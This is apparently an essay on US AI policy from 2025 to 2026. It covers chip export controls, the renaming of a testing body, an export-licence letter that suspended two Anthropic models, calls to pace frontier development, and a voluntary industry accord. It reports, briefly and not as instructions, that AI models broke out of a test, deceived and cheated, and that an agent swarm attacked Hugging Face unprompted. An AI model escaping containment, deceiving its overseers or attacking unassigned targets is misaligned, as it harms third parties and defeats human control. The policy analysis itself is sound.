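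The change had begun in the summer of 2025, when the administration let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more crudely on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials were so offended that they told companies not to buy the H20.

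Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the change to a split between security officials, who see a struggle between political systems, and technology executives, who see a market. The two groups had previously wanted the same thing, but the executives supported the controls only as long as these cost them little, and by 2025 they saw them as lost earnings. They could also argue that the controls had failed, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly competitive with OpenAI's, either without the best American chips or with chips it had obtained illegally.

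In the two-state illustration, a ban is worthwhile when *g* + *m* > *c*. The executives argued that *c*, the cost in lost sales, was large and growing. Huang also disputed *g*, the relative gain. If a ban mainly spurs China to build its own chips, it narrows the American lead over time, and selling becomes the competitive policy. Administration officials could be persuaded by this and still believe in the danger of misuse, as long as they thought *m* was too small to outweigh the rest.

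BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. For the H200 and similar chips going to China, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with a review of each case. An exporter has to certify several things:

- The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity that American buyers need.
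- Total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned users cannot get at the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country.

Screening customers is a measure against misuse, but capping China's share at half of America's serves a different purpose, since a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit would need only a small part of that number. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a concern about relative position. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also gave a commercial reason, saying in a BIS statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

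On 14 January Trump imposed the fee as a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States, as described in Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, which must pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, so the duty presumably applies to them.

Sales were slow to follow, although Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In July 2026 he told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was now holding up the trade by issuing import licences one case at a time, and the first H200s reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August (James, 2026,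 *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in a single quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them and no longer included any in its forecasts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

While one part of the embargo loosened, others tightened. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from 31 May 2026 confirming that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate. In November BIS issued a rule on the rented chips that Chhabra had complained about. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data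 centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless they belong to an American company, because BIS fears that chips sold there will end up in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly attributes the text of the agency's own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

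The resulting policy is hard to explain with any theory about what the chips might do. BIS will consider a Chinese company's application to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but it still presumes it will refuse if the company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore. The misuse framing made it respectable to deny chips and gave officials the language to justify doing so, but bargaining among hawks, chip makers and the president seems to have decided how much they denied.

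### A testing body changes its name

The government also changed what it tests AI models for. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models and write guidance on their safety. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own institute.

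CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and it still examines models before release. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He also told it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for back doors and covert influence in foreign models, and help resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. Within months, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and found them less capable than American models and much easier to hijack.

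The risks that Lutnick named are all things that people do with AI. Asking for demonstrable risks is a fair way for a laboratory with limited staff to choose among dangers, and in 2025 there was better evidence for misuse than for loss of control. Loss of control met the same standard in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. But checking foreign models for back doors and lobbying against foreign regulation do not follow from any ranking of risks by evidence. Those tasks make sense for an agency meant to help one country's industry.

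### The executive order of 2 June 2026

By the spring of 2026, hacking was the misuse that most worried Washington. Anthropic's Mythos models had proved extremely good at finding flaws in software, and Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order's deadlines concern defence. It gave officials 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government networks, and gave the Treasury the same 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would find software flaws, check them and distribute the repairs. The order also calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to defensive AI tools, and for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

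A separate section covers the release of frontier models. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government communications, decides when a model is good enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the section states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

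A test of hacking ability is of some use against loss of control, because the same skill makes a model dangerous whether a criminal or the model itself picks the target. But the benchmark covers only capability, one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out. The order provides no test of whether a model tends to act against instructions, and does not address the access that developers give their models inside their own companies. It also does not mention CAISI, although the director of the standards institute that houses CAISI is among the officials to consult. The order gives the authority to set the threshold to an intelligence agency, which suits a problem involving foreign hackers.

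Trump had been about to sign an earlier version of the order in May. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the ceremony before it abruptly called off the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said the order could have hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, the cancellation came after David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser and still an influential one, became involved. Sacks then obtained a shorter period of early access and a voluntary framework, which others had wanted to make compulsory.

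Accounts differ on how much changed between May and June. Axios describes the cancelled version as stricter. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable differences. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, which some in the industry had tried to reduce to 14, and it did not list the commerce secretary among the officials to consult. So people probably argued for the compulsory version in meetings without getting it into the leaked draft.

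Even so, the cut from 90 days to 30 shows that officials who accepted the danger objected once the remedy might delay American products. Early access was a voluntary measure against misuse, yet the president considered the earlier version a threat to American competitiveness. The administration's stated goal, in the official White House summary *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is to make sure that the best and safest technology is "deployed rapidly" against all threats. On this view speed is a defence, because hospitals and banks need the new models before hackers have equivalents.

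### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump said he had no intention of licensing AI models, his commerce secretary told an American company that it needed a licence for two models.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners, who used it to defend their systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

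Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, as reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

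Anthropic had no reliable way to check on the spot which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it would obey the directive but disagreed with it. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the flaws the model found in the demonstration were minor, already known and within the reach of other public models. It argued that no safeguard in the industry was perfect, so if a narrow failure was enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new model. It also said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

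The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. There was also real reason for concern, because only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself called the most effective model for finding and exploiting software flaws. The disputed report described a much smaller failure than a bypass of all the safeguards. Anthropic later tested a range of other models, including some of its own smaller and older ones, and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration that had caused the most alarm.

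#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

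He relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk. But section 744.22(b) concerns the services of countries like China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against a customer in a country like Canada.

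A more basic difficulty was that using Fable 5 may not be an export. Export law restricts sending technology abroad, and it treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers to questions but never receives the model. BIS had itself said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so that access ends up transferring the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

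A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. A bill to give BIS authority over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS did not yet have that authority. In December, Chhabra had similarly urged Congress and the administration to consider keeping companies from China and other countries of concern away from frontier models. Six months later, his employer became the first company to face such a restriction, which applied equally to China and Canada.

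#### How the suspension ended

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before he issued the order, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June a legal technology firm that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

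On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, all American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign staff at these partners and at Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of customers.

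The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got both models back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time and also stopped more harmless requests than before. CAISI had tested the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious failures of its safeguards, and computing power for the government's own tests and research.

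Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that it remained unclear which of these changes had satisfied the department, especially on foreigners' access. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

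### What a licence for foreigners can reach

The June letter shows that fear of misuse can also lead the government to restrict American companies. Three days after a leading American company launched its best model, the government in effect took it off the market, even though official policy was to deploy American AI as fast as possible. The administration would probably not have done this if it had cared only about the race.

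The government may have had other motives. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it suggests a wider worry about models with strong hacking skills. But the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while it only made a request to OpenAI. Without the evidence that the four members of Congress asked for, outsiders cannot say how much of this difference was due to the models and how much to the government's bad relations with Anthropic.

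Whatever the motive, choosing an export control meant that the letter sorted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the letter would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 but not a Canadian accountant, even though the criminal was at least as dangerous. The order in which the models came back also makes sense if the danger lies in the user. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was more capable of attacks, but it returned first because the government knew and trusted the organisations that would use it. Fable 5 was safer, but anyone could sign up for it.

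Lutnick probably used export law because he had few other legal powers. Congress had passed no statute that let the government hold back a dangerous model, and the president had just refused to create a licensing system by executive order. Just Security similarly concluded at the time that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no option except private letters to single companies. With the kind of power to block releases that Anthropic said it wanted, officials could have examined the model and its safeguards directly, and could have acted even if the danger involved no foreigners.

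The letter also set no limit on how large a model Anthropic could train or what the model could do inside the company's own systems, as long as the staff in charge were American. The following month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. No foreign customer or hostile user was involved, so a licence requirement of this kind would not have applied.

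## What Washington did when asked to slow its own developers

The July attack on Hugging Face did lead staff at American AI developers to demand limits on their own companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

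The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, which it says the world lacks. It does not call on any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors, so each generation might build the next faster than people could. Handing that work to a system becomes very dangerous if its goals differ from what its developers intended and nobody has noticed.

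The signatories wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. The companies are in much the same position as the two states in the illustration, except that a government could make all the companies slow down at once, while the United States and China have no government above them.

### What Amodei asked for

Over the weekend of 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.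 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He also said that researchers would use the extra time to study dangerous behaviour in models. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviours directly. He thought even an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

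His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to it at once, and he asked governments to require it of the others.
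2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step runs into antitrust law, because an agreement among the leading AI companies to improve their products more slowly could look like a cartel. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated his condition for the third step, that the United States should seek safety agreements with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

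Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk of xAI agreed too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave his support, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

### The president's two answers

President Trump replied on Sunday 13 September, speaking to reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. According to Stanciuc, he said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible, but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen".

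Either part of Trump's answer would be enough to justify a refusal. In the two-state illustration, the first part means that *L*, the value of getting ahead, is large enough to make a state race even if it believes in the danger. The second means that the chance of catastrophe is zero, so a state should race even if *L* is very small. Because Trump gave both answers, his refusal alone cannot show which of them mattered to him.

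The rivalry answer also depends on the belief answer. A country that builds the most powerful AI and then loses control of it has not won, so "whoever wins with AI wins" is true only if the winner stays in control.

Some evidence suggests that Trump sincerely disbelieved the warnings. He had dismissed fears of extinction on the Thursday before Amodei's essay, so he did not invent his doubts to answer it, though they could have been a response to the employees' letter, which was already six weeks old. On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Garekar reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world.

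But this answers only the strict version of loss of control. Amodei started from an attack that had already happened, a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, and predicted a larger attack within a year. Someone who thinks a robot takeover is absurd can still want to know why a company's models attacked a stranger, and none of Trump's remarks that weekend addressed that question.

Trump's comments on 29 September reveal more about the rivalry. At the launch of a government chatbot, he promised never to stifle AI and added that "we're leading by a lot". The week before, he had agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Asked about China at the launch, he said he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports both remarks. The Star's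 *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) presents his answer as a rejection of cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

A large lead should reassure a government whose main fear is falling behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a comfortable lead may even pause alone, since it will probably win anyway. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, which makes sense if he values the lead for its own sake. It would also make sense if he thought the lead could vanish quickly, but that is hard to reconcile with "leading by a lot".

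### Whether to trust the companies

On social media, Trump raised another objection to the proposal, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". One possible answer is that they are frightened, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the regulation would not hurt them at all. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written to suit the leading companies would keep newer rivals out. He also pointed out that AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a very damaging cyberattack, so their wish to slow down was not purely altruistic.

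People who wanted much more regulation than Sacks were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition while preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", although they too want safety talks.

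This has some merit, because an agreement that freezes the current ranking benefits the leader most, whether that is a state or a company. But OpenAI and xAI also agreed, even though they were behind Anthropic. All three might still gain from keeping out newcomers, so their agreement does not settle whether the motive was competitive. Anthropic's decision to let in embedded evaluators is harder to explain as a way of shutting out competitors, because it did so without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

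Sacks's best point was that a company frightened by its own models could slow down, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The companies did slow down to some extent. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model. But a company acting alone can delay only its own models, and its customers may go elsewhere. That problem was the reason for asking the government, and Sacks did not really answer it.

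Stanciuc points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China. All three were asking to go slower, so the usual story of an industry lobbying against safety rules does not fit these events well. Huang, who opposed a slowdown, sells chips to the whole industry. He had dismissed the risks as overblown, and his company would presumably lose sales if its customers trained fewer models.

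### An accord without penalties

On Tuesday 29 September Trump had the heads of the technology companies to lunch at the White House, and they came out with a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. It commits each company to "four layers of controls and auditing", in the words that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes:

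- robust internal controls on the development of the technology
- internal review of those controls
- an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work
- a committee of the board of directors, which evaluates the reports of the internal and external auditors

All four steps in the accord are voluntary, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Its text allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". When asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied that their leaders were "outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

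None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. A company could comply with all of them and still train the largest model its data centres can handle. If the external auditor finds that a model is improving faster than the company can learn to control it, the auditor reports this to a committee of the company's board, which is free to let development continue. The New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More auditing might have produced better warnings, but somebody would still have had to act on them.

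The accord is still better than nothing. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, but a promise that six companies made together, in public and beside the president, is harder to drop quietly. Amodei told reporters that day that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, thanks to Trump's leadership. The external auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, and in November he wrote that the accord had called for similar measures across the industry. The accord's four layers do not include the plan's other two steps, limits on pace and safety agreements with China.

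Trump had also said he would choose someone to oversee the agreement. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The June executive order had also given its main decision to the head of an intelligence agency. Intelligence officials know a great deal about what foreign powers might do with a model, but they don't usually deal with whether an American company can control its own model.

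The accord's name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Researchers such as Katzke and Futerman use the term for the kind of system they most fear losing control of. The administration now uses it for a national achievement and for a chatbot that may soon help people apply for passports.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

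While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a law that would have made much of this compulsory. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call describes what it would have done:

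- It would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

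Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the debate and the vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

Cruz gave several reasons. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws. He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, and he thought Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors. He said he shared the safety concerns and was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on his own bill on catastrophic risk.

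The complaint about haste was reasonable. The bill did not have a number yet, and few major laws pass by unanimous consent. Warner probably expected an objection and wanted the public to see who made it, five weeks before the midterm elections. So the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill after a normal debate.

Elsewhere in the Senate, negotiators had a draft bill in mid-September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

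The division was also not simply between the parties. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican, had sought unanimous consent for an AI Emergency Button Act two weeks before Warner's attempt and had also failed. Josh Hawley, another Republican, called on 29 September for compulsory testing of models before deployment, citing national security.

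House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had been at the White House lunch, promised to keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price.

### The argument that regulation helps China

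Cruz mentioned China almost in passing, but for the past two years he and the Trump administration have treated competition with China as more important than regulation. They reason that American safety rules slow down only American companies, and that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In their view, each new rule, however sensible, therefore brings China closer to that advantage.

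The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" in his essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He thinks it persists because it suits technology companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who prefer a simple story. Since every country can make the same argument about its rival, all of them end up with weaker safeguards, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

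In Washington, the argument that a bill will help China works against almost any bill, because a senator can make it without knowing what the bill says. A senator who objects to the powers of a safety board has to read the text and suggest something better, as Cruz did with his judges. Where a single senator can stop a bill, the China argument also does not have to convince a majority, only make delay look responsible.

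Even people who want a slowdown accept much of the reasoning. Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The remaining debate is about how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead, and it leaves out anyone who thinks the lead itself is the wrong goal.

#### The best case for it

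The argument is still serious. In the two-state illustration, the United States has very little reason to hold back alone if China will race regardless. Holding back together would require some way to check what China was doing, and nobody has yet built one for AI. The employees conceded this in their letter when they asked the government to help develop the tools.

Amodei's first reason for slowing down, that AI is speeding up AI research, is also a reason to fear delay. If it is, a company that pauses for two months could fall more than two months behind, because a rival may use that time to build a better AI research assistant that improves all its later work. The faster progress becomes, the further behind a given delay might leave the company, and the harder it would be to catch up.

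Someone who thinks Warner's bill is harmless could still worry about what the board would do in five years, under a different president. A board that begins by asking for 45 days of access can later ask for 90, and a company cannot ignore a regulator as it can a voluntary accord.

#### Why safety rules need not cost the lead

The simplest reply is that most of the rules under discussion would hardly slow developers down. Warner's 45 days apply to release. While the board examines a finished model, the developer can train the next one, and the bill as described does not stop its own researchers from using the new model. The delay to sales would cost money, and hospitals and banks would have to wait longer for a model that could help them find flaws in their software, but the national lead in research would be much the same.

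The administration had itself accepted delays of similar length. Trump's June order invited companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and Lutnick's export-control letter that month kept Anthropic's best models from the public for more than two weeks. If a 45-day delay before a release would make America lose the race to China, a 30-day delay should be alarming too, and it is hard to believe that the extra 15 days made the difference. Warner's bill added compulsion and a board whose standards would apply to American developers whether or not a foreign spy was involved.

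Abiri goes further in his reply, arguing that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even as a way to win. He gives three reasons. First, leads in AI do not last. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Second, rules can help an industry, as environmental standards for cars did by giving rise to Tesla and BYD. Third, an unregulated race directly damages national security, because it spreads tools for propaganda and biological weapons and ends in AI systems that nobody can control.

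The first point could also be used against him. A lead that lasts only months is worth less, which lowers *L*, but it is also easier to lose, so a supporter of the race could use the same figures to argue against any delay. The comparison with cars is weak too. Emission standards created demand for a different product, the electric car, whereas a safety test makes the same product slower or more expensive to bring to market. A test might create demand if customers will pay more for AI they can trust, as Huang seemed to suggest at the White House when he said that companies earn trust through safety. His third point is the strongest because it does not depend on who is ahead.

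In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what a lead would be worth. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. The case for racing assumes both that AI will be powerful enough to decide the contest and that its developers will still control it.

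All these replies work better for audits, tests and incident reports than for pacing. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and if Chinese companies don't slow down too, the American lead will shrink. He says a coordinated strategy would not sacrifice the lead. That can be true only if the lead is large enough to survive some shrinking, or if something else holds China back, which is presumably why he wants to keep the export controls. Neither the accord nor Warner's bill addressed this harder question.

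### After the midterms

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. The Democrats then won both houses and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Without it, supporters would need two thirds of each house, including many Republicans.

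At the end of November Amodei published an outline of what such a law should contain. He wants developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. He also wants a "speed limit" that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on the outline, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI policy closely, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

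The first three items extend what the companies accepted in September, at least on paper. The last two would limit what a company may do with its own models on its own computers, before anyone outside the company has seen them. The argument about China applies most strongly to these two.

At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of making a model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

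## How loss-of-control arguments can be made compatible with rivalry

Trump's answers in September 2026 suggest that a government has to choose between worrying about loss of control and competing with China. Several people who are very worried about loss of control disagree. Some want to stop a rival's dangerous project by threatening to sabotage it. Others want the United States to get far enough ahead that it can be careful later, or to adopt safety measures that hardly slow anyone down. A government that wants to keep racing can accept all of these proposals, because the burden falls on the rival, comes later, or is small.

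### Sabotage as self-defence

If China built an AI system that it could not control, Americans would suffer too. So when another country is building the system, the risk of losing control becomes a reason to act against that country, and stopping the project looks like self-defence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a national security plan on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

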